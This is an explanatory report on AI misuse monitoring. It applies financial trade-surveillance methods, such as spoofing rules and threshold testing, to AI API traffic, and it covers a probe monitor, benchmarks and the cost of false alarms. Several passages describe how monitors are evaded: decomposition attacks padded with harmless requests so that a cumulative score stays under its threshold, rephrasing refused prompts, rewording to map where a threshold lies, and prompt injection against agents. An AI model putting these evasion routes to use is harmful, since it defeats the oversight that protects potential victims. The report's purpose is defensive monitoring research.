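# Applying financial market surveillance methods to misuse detection in AI API traffic

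## How trade surveillance works and what AI providers monitor

Trade surveillance is the monitoring of orders and trades for market abuse, chiefly manipulation and insider dealing. In the United States, this is done by stockbrokers, exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces securities law, oversees all of them. Companies that offer AI models through an API, a programming interface that lets customers' software call the model, do similar monitoring. They search customers' requests for signs that someone is using a model to break into computers, defraud people or do other harm. In both fields, nearly all activity is innocent, and somebody has to decide which small part a person should review.

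Market abuse takes several forms. Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. Wash trading is buying and selling between accounts with the same owner to make a market look busier than it is. Insider dealing is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty not to use it. According to an older Markets Media article, FINRA looks for insider dealing by starting from unusual price or volume movements and then mapping the relationships between the people who traded profitably. Spoofing is easier to follow from beginning to end than insider dealing because it leaves traces in the orders themselves.

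### One spoof, from order to outcome

The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Frank Cerisano, a Las Vegas trader who settled without admitting the allegations, reconstructs trading in an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a stock) after the regular session closed on January 10, 2025. At 6:25 p.m. the highest price any buyer offered was $61.58 and the lowest price any seller would accept was $62.04. The gap had averaged about one cent during the day, and when it is as wide as 46 cents, a few orders can move the price.

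Over the next five minutes, Cerisano allegedly entered nine sell orders totaling 5,600 shares through an account at one broker, each priced lower than the last, which pulled the best offer down to $61.65. Meanwhile, Cerisano bought 15,700 shares at an average of $61.67 through an account at another broker, then cancelled the remaining sell orders, and the best offer returned to $62.04. A minute later, Cerisano did the reverse, entering ten buy orders at rising prices through one account and selling 15,700 shares through the other at an average of $61.85. The round trip took about eleven minutes and made roughly $2,884.

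Neither broker could see the full pattern. One saw a customer enter small orders and withdraw them, which traders routinely do for honest reasons. The other saw a customer buy a fund and sell it at a profit a few minutes later.

Cerisano had reason to divide his trading this way. The SEC alleges that in February 2021 he spoofed through a single account, and that the broker caught it within a day. He placed a hidden order to buy 2,000 shares at $56.02, then four visible sell orders at falling prices within 55 seconds. The sell orders made up as much as 84% of the visible shares offered at the ten best price levels. He bought 1,295 shares and cancelled all four sell orders two seconds after the last purchase. A compliance officer emailed him a description of the sequence with definitions of spoofing and layering, wrote again about two later episodes, and told him in May that the firm would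 close the account. By late June he had accounts at three more brokers, and he eventually traded through eight. He also asked the original broker to take him back on the condition that he trade on only one side of the market, which the SEC treats as an attempt to add another account to the scheme.

Brokers do this monitoring partly because FINRA requires it. Rule 3110 requires a firm to review trading in its own and its employees' accounts for manipulation and insider trading, and to investigate any suspicious trade promptly. For customer trading, FINRA's *Manipulative Trading*, a guide to its examiners' findings, criticizes firms that review alerts late, keep no record of their conclusions, or fail to look for patterns across multiple days and customers.

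An exchange receives orders from many brokers, but it sees only the orders that reach its own market. Cerisano's decoy orders reached an exchange because he needed other traders to react to them, but his real purchases often did not. Retail brokers commonly fill customers' orders themselves or pass them to a trading firm that does. According to the New York Stock Exchange, its surveillance group makes preliminary investigations of member firms and can issue cautionary letters, its enforcement group handles more serious matters, and FINRA does part of the work under contract.

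FINRA is the first party in the chain that can connect both halves. It combines its own reporting systems with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database to which brokers and exchanges report each order from start to finish. With these it covered all trading in US-listed equities and options in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA's monthly *Potential Manipulation Report* to brokers includes a category for the arrangement Cerisano allegedly used, "relationship" layering, in which one market participant places the baiting orders and another gets the trade. A broker with such an exception (an instance that fits the pattern) learns the date, stock, times and number of shares, but not the name of the other firm, which FINRA replaces with a number that stays the same from month to month. Whether Cerisano's later brokers ever received such an exception is not public.

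Most alerts never lead to a court case. In *Expanding Rapid Remediation*, FINRA's head of surveillance, Feral Talib, says that most of the issues FINRA identifies at brokers are inadvertent, and that it runs an informal programme with more than 40 surveillance patterns to get them fixed. One firm labelled an institutional customer's account as its own and so misreported about 30 million events, which disrupted several of FINRA's patterns. FINRA opens a formal investigation, usually conducted by an attorney and an investigator, only after it has identified a likely and significant violation. It can discipline only brokers and the people who work for them, so a case against Cerisano, who was by this time trading for himself, needed the SEC.

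The SEC's Market Abuse Unit investigated with FINRA's help and sued in August 2026. The SEC (2026) announced a settlement, which still needs a court's approval, that would require Cerisano to give up $1,115,672 in alleged profits, with interest, and pay a penalty of $334,702, or 30% of the gain. For five years, he would also have to give a copy of the complaint and the judgment to any broker where he holds an account. The SEC counts at least 3,000 separate spoofs. The lawsuit came five and a half years after the first broker's email, so early detection by one firm did very little to stop him.

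Some cases also lead to criminal charges. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) brought a similar two-broker case against Mingran Wang, a California day trader, and the Justice Department filed charges alongside it. Wang pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions*. Cancelling an order is legal, so a spoofing case depends on proving intent, and some of that evidence here came from outside the order data. Wang admitted to investigators that he had tried "to walk the price up", and a search of his home allegedly found a book called *How Stocks Are Manipulated*.

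### How much FINRA processes

FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). An event is a step in the life of an order, such as its entry, cancellation or a trade. FINRA runs hundreds of surveillance algorithms and patterns over such data, according to its *Technology*. In 2025, FINRA conducted surveillance for 35 exchanges, oversaw about 3,200 firms, and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

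FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists a daily flow of 315.4 billion events in 2020 and 716.0 billion in 2024, while market abuse referrals fell from 1,781 to 1,369. With the 2025 figures included, the data nearly tripled in five years and referrals stayed roughly level. One plausible reason is that the number of investigators limits referrals more than the number of events does, though FINRA gives no explanation. The figures are a poor guide to how common abuse is, because a single spoof produces dozens of events, a single case may include thousands of spoofs, and undetected abuse appears in neither total.

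### Trade surveillance and transaction monitoring

Banks run a different system, transaction monitoring, which searches payments for money laundering and other financial crime. FINRA staff describe laundering in three stages: placement, which brings illicit money into the financial system; layering, which disguises where the money came from or where it is going; and integration, which returns it to the legitimate economy. The term "layering" causes confusion because in trade surveillance it refers to orders stacked at different prices. US brokers must run both systems, and both can apply to the same account because profits from market manipulation are illicit proceeds.

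The regimes differ in where the offence takes place. A spoof consists of orders, so an analyst with complete order data can see most of the offence. A bank can see the customer, sum and recipient of a suspicious payment, but not the bribe or drug sale behind it. Anti-money-laundering law therefore requires the bank to establish who its customers are, notice when their payments do not fit what it knows about them, and report its suspicions to authorities who can investigate further.

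Proposals for monitoring AI customers often start from the rules for banks, with good reason. Like a bank, an AI provider deals with its own customers, handles only part of their activity, and is usually far from where the harm occurs. It has no equivalent of the Consolidated Audit Trail to show what the same customer does elsewhere. Know-your-customer rules also provide a complete set of duties that legislators can copy.

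Examining a sequence of actions for signs of abuse is the core of trade surveillance, and the bank's regime has less to offer on how to do it. US futures exchanges, for example, must have automated systems that can flag patterns and anomalies, compare trading statistics and reconstruct the sequence of market activity (Williams, 2024, *AI in Compliance Monitoring*). An AI provider would want much the same capabilities to review what a customer did over a week.

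### What API traffic consists of

A customer's program sends the provider a request containing the prompt, settings such as the choice of model, and usually standing instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. The provider runs the model and returns a response, which may be prose, code or an instruction for the customer's software to use a tool. Each request includes a key, a secret string the provider uses to identify whom to bill. Each key belongs to an account opened by a person or company, and an organization may group many users and keys under one contract. The provider stores a record of these exchanges in a log, which typically holds the time, the key, the model, the internet address and the length of the request and response, along with the text itself unless the contract rules that out.

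When a reseller sells API access through a cloud service or its own product, every request carries the reseller's key, and the provider may know nothing about the end user. Brokers have the same problem with omnibus accounts, in which an intermediary pools the trades of many clients. FINRA warns that people planning to inflate a small company's stock price and then sell sometimes accumulate the shares in foreign omnibus accounts.

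Even with a direct customer, the provider sees only part of the activity. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages in a typical application built on a large language model (LLM). The user submits a prompt. The customer's software looks up the available tools, sends a combined prompt to the model and receives a plan. It then runs the tools, sends the results to the model, receives a final response and delivers it to the user. If the customer runs that software itself, the provider handles only the messages going into and out of the model. It doesn't see what the user originally typed or what the tools did unless the software copies that information into a prompt.

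Providers look for four main kinds of misuse in this traffic:

- Cyberattack: the customer uses the model to find weaknesses in software, to write code that exploits them, or to carry out the intrusion.
- Weapons help: the customer seeks knowledge that would bring someone closer to a biological, chemical or other weapon. There may be only a handful of requests, and one good answer could be enough.
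- Fraud: the customer produces scam messages, false identities or forged documents, often in bulk and often hard to tell from ordinary marketing when read singly.
- Unauthorized copying: the customer sends the model large numbers of prompts and trains another model on the responses, a technique known as distillation.

Of these, copying most resembles market manipulation. Any one prompt can be harmless, the offence lies in the volume and pattern of prompts, and all of the material passes through the provider's own systems. Trade surveillance methods need more adaptation for the other three.

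### Measuring detection

A monitor is an automated system that scores API traffic for signs of misuse. When some activity meets a rule or passes a threshold, the monitor issues an alert, and when a human investigator opens one or more alerts for review, they become a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100,000 active accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and that its monitor gives these results in a week:

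| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All accounts | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all activity that is abusive, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of abusive activity that triggers an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent activity that triggers an alert, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be abuse, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Eleven in twelve alerts therefore concern innocent customers, even though the monitor flags only one innocent account in a hundred.

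If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With 10 abusive accounts instead of 100, the same monitor's precision drops below 1%. The result also depends on the unit counted. Cerisano's alleged scheme can be counted as 3,000 spoofs, eight accounts or one man, and a provider that counts requests will get different rates from one that counts accounts or organizations.

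### Where trades and prompts differ

A trade record is a row of fixed fields. FINRA's monthly report gives brokers the symbol, the side of the market, the number of orders and shares, and the best prices at the start and end of each exception, and a surveillance rule can use these fields directly. Keeping such data complete takes effort. Williams recounts that in 2024 the US futures regulator fined J.P. Morgan $200 million over gaps in the data fed to its surveillance systems.

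Unlike a trade order, a prompt has no side (buy or sell) and no price. Zhang and colleagues argue that faults in conventional software usually have explicit symptoms, whereas attacks on language models cause failures that depend on context and are hard to measure with standard metrics. They propose other measures, including the distance between a prompt and everyday queries, which a system can calculate by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A large distance shows that a prompt is unusual, but a specialist's honest question may be just as unusual as a dangerous one.

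The law also defines market abuse. The Securities Exchange Act prohibits creating the appearance of active trading to induce others to buy or sell, and every broker, exchange and regulator works from the same text. An AI provider mostly enforces its own terms of use, which differ from those of its competitors. Asking a model how hacking or fraud works is generally not a crime, even though hacking and fraud themselves are.

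Misuse can also be hard to distinguish from legitimate use. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who poses as a novelist and asks for a scene in which someone enters a restricted room without the key. A real novelist might send the same words. Orders are ambiguous too, since honest traders constantly cancel them, but the sequence of decoy, purchase and cancellation is strong evidence of manipulation. Prompt logs often lack the deciding fact, such as whether the customer has permission to test a network or is writing a book. Unlike an order, a prompt may include a statement of purpose, but that statement may be false.

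Finally, the harm from a spoof occurs inside the market, where the SEC could calculate the profit from eleven minutes of trading to the nearest dollar. A provider seldom learns whether a customer sent the phishing email or ran the code, so it has trouble confirming that an alert was correct, and its estimates of precision and recall are less reliable than the table above suggests. A court can also order a spoofer to pay back the money, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. A provider does have the advantage of being able to check a response before releasing it, whereas Cerisano's first broker wrote to him the day after the trade.

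## Alert rules and thresholds

An alert rule replaces a description of abuse with measurements a computer can take. Since order records don't show intent, surveillance teams look for behavior that spoofing requires and honest traders rarely show: placing decoy orders large enough for others to notice, trading on the opposite side while those orders are open, and then quickly canceling them.

Getting such a rule into service can take a year. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, describes a process that took about twelve months at Citigroup's London brokerage. The surveillance team first agreed on a scenario with the compliance staff who advised the traders. It then wrote down what the rule had to do, and the technology department turned that document into a specification. Programmers built the rule and its future users tested it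 before the bank switched it on.

### A spoofing rule with numbers

Suppose a broker writes a spoofing rule for one stock (the thresholds and orders here are invented). Let *q* be the number of shares in a customer's visible orders on one side of the market, and *Q* the number of all visible shares at the ten best prices on that side. Let *e* be the number of shares the customer trades on the opposite side while those orders stand. Finally, let *c* be the part of *q* that the customer cancels within ten seconds of the last opposite-side trade. The rule issues an alert when

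*q*/*Q* ≥ 25%, *e* ≥ 500 and *c*/*q* ≥ 90%.

Customer A places a hidden order to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00. Over the next 20 seconds, A adds visible sell orders at $20.06, $20.05 and $20.04, totaling 5,000 shares. Other traders are offering 7,500 shares at the ten best prices, so A accounts for 40% of the 12,500 shares on offer. Another trader, seeing all this supply, sells 1,000 shares to A at $20.00. Three seconds later, A cancels every sell order.

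| Customer | Share of visible orders | Opposite-side trade | Cancelled within 10 seconds | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1,000 | 100% | Yes |
| B | 6% | 1,000 | 100% | No |
| C | 40% | 1,000 | 40% | No |
| D | 40% | 1,000 | 0% | No |

B behaves like a market maker, a firm that quotes prices to buy and sell all day and constantly revises them. C sold 3,000 of the 5,000 shares before cancelling the rest, so those orders were open to real trades. D did what A did but waited 15 seconds to cancel, so the rule misses it. A limit of 20 seconds would catch D, but it would also flag a larger number of honest traders who changed their minds.

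The team might also require that the decoys outnumber the shares actually traded. That condition would have missed Cerisano's alleged trading in January 2025, because he bought nearly three times as many shares as he offered in decoys. Each added condition removes some false alerts but gives spoofers another way to avoid detection. No choice of thresholds would have produced an alert at the broker that received his decoys, because *e* was zero there.

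### Large compared with what?

A 25% share of the visible orders is remarkable in a heavily traded stock, but a single honest order may exceed it in a thinly traded one. Many firms ignore such differences. In *Market Watch 69* (2022), a newsletter on market conduct, the FCA criticized firms that used the same threshold for all instruments. The size of a notable price move usually differs considerably between shares in a small company, shares in a FTSE 100 company, government bonds and corporate bonds. A common threshold is therefore too high for some instruments and too low for others. If a firm sets it for the most sensitive instrument, the others produce many useless alerts.

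One remedy is to compare each customer with similar customers. If *x* is the customer's figure, *m* the average of the peer group and *s* its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), the customer's distance from the group is

*z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*.

If market makers cancel an average of 94% of their orders, with a standard deviation of 3 points, a customer who cancels 95% has a *z* of 0.3 in that group, which is not unusual. If private investors average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same customer has a *z* of 4.3 among them. The result depends heavily on who is in the group, so a spoofer who passes for a market maker can look normal.

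The other common baseline is the customer's own past activity. It picks up sudden changes, such as an account that triples its order size in the week before a takeover. It doesn't work for new customers, or for customers who have spoofed since their first day, because their spoofing matches their history. An AI provider would face the same difficulties. It would need to know what kind of customer it has, because many requests about breaking into computers are expected from a security company that tests clients' networks, while a recipe app should send none.

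### Testing a threshold

Once a threshold is in place, the team can test it by reviewing samples of activity from just above and just below it. Banks do this in transaction monitoring, where it is called above-the-line and below-the-line testing, and the method works equally well for trade surveillance.

Suppose that in one quarter 4,000 order sequences met the other conditions of the spoofing rule but had a share of visible orders between 20% and 25%, so none produced an alert. Analysts review a random sample of 200 and find six they would have escalated. That is 3%, which implies about 120 missed sequences and is a good reason to lower the threshold. If they had found none, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 60 sequences, because dividing three by the sample size gives a rough 95% upper limit when a sample contains no cases. If a review of 200 alerts from just above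 the threshold also finds none worth escalating, the team can raise the threshold and miss few real cases.

Sampling of this kind reveals a badly chosen threshold, but not a bug in the rule or data that never reached it, and these problems can last for years. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) gives three examples, each from an unnamed firm.

The first firm bought a system to flag possible insider dealing when a large price move coincided with a news story. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the rule produced no alerts for over three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked why it had not reported some suspicious trades.

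A second firm wrote its own rule for corporate bonds, meant to flag sharp price moves within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, the rule also required the firm to have traded the bond on the day of the move. This made no difference for bonds traded every day, but a customer could buy a rarely traded bond on Monday and see the price jump on Wednesday without triggering an alert. The error went unnoticed for several years because the rule kept producing good alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA. At the third firm, orders that some clients sent directly to one trading venue never reached the surveillance system, while the rest of the business generated alerts as usual.

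The FCA also asked nine investment banks how they tested their alert rules for front running (trading ahead of a client's order). About half concentrated on calibrating parameters, yet bad calibration caused none of the three failures above. A more useful test would be to run an invented case of abuse through the whole system and check whether it produces an alert.

The FCA also found defects in the design of the rules themselves. Some firms looked for insider dealing only in the 24 hours before an announcement, although insiders may have known the news for much longer. Some didn't monitor cancelled orders, which are needed to calculate *c* in the spoofing rule. According to the FCA, some firms that bought their software didn't understand how its alerts worked.

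In 2018 the FCA fined the UK arm of Interactive Brokers £1,049,412 for weak post-trade monitoring. The firm had handed the work to a group team in the United States, and Sharecast's *FCA slaps £1m fine on Interactive Brokers UK* quotes the regulator's finding that the UK firm "failed to adequately input into the design and calibration" of the system. The FCA also fined the brokers BGC and GFI £4,775,200 for deficient manual, automatic and communications surveillance between 2016 and 2018.

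Citigroup's case is the most instructive of them because the FCA considered the bank's process for building rules well defined, yet the bank still paid £12,553,800. It had not begun the required assessment of which kinds of abuse it was exposed to until December 2017, and it then found significant gaps. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA was still warning wholesale banks about failures that had led to undetected gaps in monitoring.

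The FCA can catch some of these failures because it uses its own surveillance of order data from UK trading venues, described in *Market Watch 67*, as well as firms' reports. No regulator collects API traffic in this way, so an AI provider has to find its own broken alerts.

### Rules for API traffic

The API counterpart of a suspicious order is a request that a monitor has given a high score, say on a scale from 0 to 100. Scoring each request is enough to catch a customer who asks outright for working malware, but not one who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces, so the provider also needs a running total of scores for each account.

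A simple sum would put every busy account over the threshold eventually. The cumulative sum, a standard method in industrial quality control, avoids this by subtracting an allowance from each score and never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance).

Suppose a customer's six requests score 30, 35, 25, 40, 30 and 45, none of which would stand out alone. The rule subtracts an allowance of 10 from each score and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The total rises to 20, 45, 60, 90, 110 and 145, so with a threshold of 100, the fifth request triggers an alert. An ordinary developer whose requests score 5, 12, 3, 30, 8 and 4 finishes with a total of 12.

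The first customer could avoid an alert by putting one harmless request with a score of zero between each pair of suspicious ones, because the total would then peak at 95. This tactic is realistic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites earlier work on decomposition attacks, which split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In that work, mixing in random harmless tasks made the attacks harder to recognize. A smaller allowance would help, but it would also produce more alerts about busy innocent customers.

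Some warning signs have little to do with how dangerous any one request looks. Zhang and colleagues suggest several that a provider could turn into triggers:

- The customer submits several near-duplicates of a request that the model has refused.
- The purpose of a session shifts abruptly, for instance from general questions to running code or reaching sensitive data.
- Usage repeatedly comes close to a quota without exceeding it.
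- Successive prompts differ by only a word or two, which may mean that someone is mapping the model's behavior in order to copy it.

A rule for detecting customers who rephrase refused prompts needs numerical thresholds, such as three prompts within an hour that are each at least 90% similar to a refused one. This rule would also flag a nurse who rephrases a question about drug overdoses after an unhelpful refusal. An alert is therefore a reason to review what the customer was asking for, but closing the account automatically would be a poor response.

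### Choosing between blocking, review and logging

A provider can log a suspicious exchange, send it to a person for review, block the response or suspend the account. These actions do different amounts of harm to an innocent customer, so each needs its own threshold. If *C* is the cost of acting against an innocent customer and *H* the harm avoided by acting against an abusive one, action is worthwhile when the probability of abuse exceeds

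*C*/(*C* + *H*).

| Action | Cost if innocent (*C*) | Harm avoided if abusive (*H*) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Human review | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Block the response | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Suspend the account | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The units are invented, but the ordering should hold for most fraud and much hacking. It does not hold for requests for help with weapons. If blocking one answer avoids 9,990 units of harm, the threshold for blocking drops to 0.1%, and the provider should block first and review afterwards. The formula also requires the actual probability of abuse, and a monitor's score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance, particularly when abuse is rare.

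US brokers also block some orders in advance and review executed trades afterwards. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that give customers access to an exchange. Their systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, if its price or size is out of bounds, if it looks like an accidental duplicate, or if the customer may not trade that security. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades so they can look for problems that checks on single orders would miss.

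Most of these pre-trade checks use facts about the order and the customer's limits, so a computer can settle them at once. Cerisano's decoys would have passed because they were small orders at plausible prices. Even simple checks can fail. Weak controls at Citigroup's London brokerage allowed the sale of $1.4 billion of European shares that should not have been sold. The FCA fined the brokerage £27,766,200, according to CMS's *FCA/PRA*. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it a further £33,880,000 in its *Final Notice* (2024).

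Real-time blocking can be more useful to a provider than to a broker, because a single request for a dangerous recipe may be recognizable by itself. It is less effective against unauthorized copying, which no single message reveals. Customers' software expects a response within seconds, and human review normally takes longer, so most traffic is reviewed after delivery. A second, more accurate monitor can partly substitute for human review before delivery by checking only what a first monitor, which uses less compute, has flagged.

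### Reflection AI's monitor

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, is the most detailed public account of a real-time monitor. It describes a probe built for the company's language model, Beam. Unlike a text monitor, which is a second language model that reads the conversation, a probe is a small classifier that reads the first model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally while processing each token (a word or part of a word). The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds little computation.

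For every token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam and condenses them to 64. It uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, which carries information forward from earlier in the conversation, and then produces a harm score between 0 and 1. The memory serves a similar purpose to the cumulative sum above, except that the probe has learned from examples what to retain. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a large language model.

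Alfano and colleagues trained the monitor on about 52,000 conversations from real use, outside vendors and an automated attacker that repeatedly sought harmful help from a target model. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled more than a million of them as harmful or harmless. Chunks for which the labelling process gave inconsistent answers were left unlabelled and excluded from both training and testing. This probably makes the test easier than real traffic, where a monitor also has to score the doubtful cases.

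The calibration had two steps. The researchers first chose separate thresholds for users' requests and for the model's assistance, because harmless requests and harmless answers produce different ranges of scores. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, which is data kept apart for this purpose. They repeated the procedure with a limit of 1%. For comparison, they calibrated several text monitors in the same way, including Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On new test conversations the results were:

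| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful chunks detected, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 1% setting | 0.98% | 1.22% |

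The probe's 20-point lead in the first row is for flagging individual chunks. For detecting whether a conversation contained misuse at all, its lead at the 5% setting is only 1.5 points. The probe is therefore much better for interrupting a response at the right place, but only slightly better for selecting conversations to review, unless the provider can tolerate only very few false alerts. Kimi K3 was also at a disadvantage because it is a general-purpose model and read each chunk only once, while the probe was trained on this exact task. Kimi K3 also gave whole-number scores, so its threshold could not be finely calibrated. At the 1% setting it flagged 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation conversations, compared with the probe's 38, and so used only part of the false-alert allowance.

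Tests on other data support the FCA's objection to common thresholds. With the thresholds fixed at the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, 6.93% of harmless conversations from real deployment and 19.30% of harmless conversations from the security company Gray Swan, though the last figure is very uncertain. A provider that calibrated on one kind of customer could misjudge the false-positive rate on another by a factor of ten or more. The text monitors did better than the probe on the coding sessions, where Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, and on isolated requests when the permitted false-positive rate was low.

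The probe also flagged most of a set of known attacks. Gray Swan's automated attacker had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of attempts, and the researchers estimate that only 0.56% would have succeeded without being flagged by the end of the model's turn. The attacker had run against Beam without the probe, so it got no feedback from the probe. Even so, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors.

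In the test, Beam ran on four graphics processors (GPUs), and customers received each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those GPUs and 64 users were active, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about a fifth. The researchers estimate that text monitors need far more computation than the probe, even when they can reuse most of their earlier processing.

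A probe works only for the model it was trained on, and only for someone with access to that model's activations. A reseller or regulator with only the text couldn't run one. The provider must also train a new probe for each new model, and a process as slow as Citigroup's would leave that model unmonitored for a year.

### Benchmarks and deployed systems

Timing matters for any monitor that is supposed to prevent harm. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 conversations that records when each misuse began and when it was complete. In one example, an AI agent drafts a phishing email, commits at message 25 to sending it, collects the victims' passwords, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The first flag counts as timely if it comes between messages 25 and 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and a flag at message 71 would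 come after the attacker had been sent the data.

The benchmark covers decomposition attacks and also prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The customer may be innocent in a prompt injection. The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups and scored each on how well it ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injection. All the monitors were poor at flagging decomposition attacks at the right time. A late flag is still useful to a provider that wants to suspend an abusive account, as it was to Cerisano's first broker, but it is of little use to one that wants to withhold the answer.

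A language model wrote the agent's side of these conversations and made up its tool results, so real attacks may look different. The false-positive limit is also high, at 10% of harmless conversations. Reflection's probe timed its alerts moderately well on different data. Its first flag came within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful conversations, before that chunk in 279, and after it in 795. The probe raised no flag in the other 168.

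Deployed classifiers need much lower false-positive rates. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and responses for dangerous content, refused 0.05% of production traffic. The version described a year earlier raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Because nearly all traffic is innocent, the new classifier's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, a hundredth of the 5% setting in Reflection's study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because their units differ and a classifier can raise a false alert at many points in a long conversation.

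In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models would have blocked 98.7% of the conversations that testers had marked as relevant to biological weapons. The calculation did not account for people who try new wording after a block. Because this figure describes testers and Anthropic's describes ordinary customers, comparing them doesn't show which company has the better classifier.

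### How much to tell customers

Financial regulations are public, but each firm sets its own alert thresholds. EU law lists indicators of market manipulation, but a trader can't look up how many shares a particular broker considers suspicious. The FCA warns about having salespeople and traders spot abuse, partly because they may learn what leads to an escalation and tell clients.

AI providers have the same reason to keep their thresholds secret. A customer who knows that three rephrased requests cause an alert will stop at two. Zhang and colleagues describe near-quota usage, which is what one would expect when a limit is public. Secrecy only helps up to a point, because an attacker can reword a blocked request until it gets through and learn roughly where the threshold lies. Logging requests without blocking them doesn't reveal the threshold, but the attacker still gets an answer.

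Honest customers deserve some explanation. A developer whose product fails once in two thousand requests needs to know whether the cause is a bug or a policy, and a security researcher needs to know which work requires permission in advance. It is sensible for the provider to publish the prohibited uses with examples, tell customers which category a blocked response fell under, and offer an appeal, while keeping scores and thresholds private. Where a single answer could do great harm, the provider might give only a general notice.

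The closure of his account would have sent Cerisano elsewhere even without his first broker's explanations, though these arguably taught him what to avoid. Reviewing a random sample of activity below the threshold gives some protection against customers who have worked out where it is, and supplies the data for below-the-line testing.

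## What false alarms cost

The precision formula given earlier comes from Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives. Call one continuous exchange between a customer and a model a session. The probability that a session is abusive, given that it triggered an alert, is

P(abuse | alert) = P(alert | abuse) × P(abuse) / P(alert).

The top of the fraction is *rb*, the recall times the base rate. P(alert) also includes the innocent sessions that trigger an alert, which add *f*(1 − *b*), where *f* is the false-positive rate. Substituting both gives the earlier formula, which is easier to apply in the form of odds:

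odds of abuse after an alert = odds of abuse before it × *r*/*f*.

The ratio *r*/*f* measures how strong an alert is as evidence of abuse. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a ratio of 900, but whether that is high enough depends on how rare abuse is.

### Ten million sessions a day

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are abusive (all figures in this example are invented). A monitor that catches 90 of the abusive sessions and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only 0.9% of its alerts would be correct. Catching all 100 abusive sessions would raise this precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% while still catching 90 would raise it to 8.3%.

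If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert and is paid $60 an hour, each alert costs $10 to review. The provider pays about $100,900 a day, or about $1,100 for each abusive session it finds, and needs about 210 reviewers on duty every day. Each reviewer reads 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift and sees a real case about once every two days. People who do this for months may well start dismissing alerts out of habit.

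Suppose a second monitor checks the flagged sessions before a person does, and keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. About 86 true and 200 false alerts remain, and precision rises to 30%. Review now costs $33 per abusive session found, and six reviewers can do the work, but the provider misses four or five more abusive sessions a day.

All of this depends on the 2% figure, which a provider can easily get wrong. The second monitor may well flag only 2% of ordinary innocent traffic but a larger share of the 10,000 innocent sessions that reach it. Those sessions, such as one where a security tester writes an exploit, are the ones that most resemble abuse, and whatever caused the first monitor to flag them may cause the second to flag them as well.

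| False alerts the second monitor keeps | False alerts left | Precision | Review cost per abusive session found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 30% | $33 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4.1% | $244 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.8% | $1,180 |

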